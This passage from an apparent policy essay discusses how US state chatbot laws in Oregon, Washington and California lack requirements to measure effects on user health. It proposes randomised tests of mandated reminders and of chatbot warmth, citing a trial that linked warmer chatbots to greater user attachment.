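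None of these laws appears to require a company to keep a holdout or measure how its chatbot affects users' health over time. The nearest equivalents are Oregon's required annual filings, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), and Washington's required annual public reports, which cover help for users in crisis, according to the law firm BakerHostetler. If a company reported only how many people it had referred to a helpline, the figure would, like a count of removed posts, show how often the safeguard operated but not whether anyone was safer.

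Companies could test some of the new safeguards while complying with the law. California's reminders may achieve very little, since most TikTok users skipped a similar prompt almost at once. A company can't withhold the reminders from minors, but it could show a more prominent version to a random half of those users and compare how long each half kept talking.

The limits on engagement techniques have better support. Kirk and colleagues found in a randomised trial that a warmer chatbot increased attachment, although they studied only adults and found no damage to health. Under the "minimum viable evidence" approach, this evidence could justify testing a less warm version on a random group of users.
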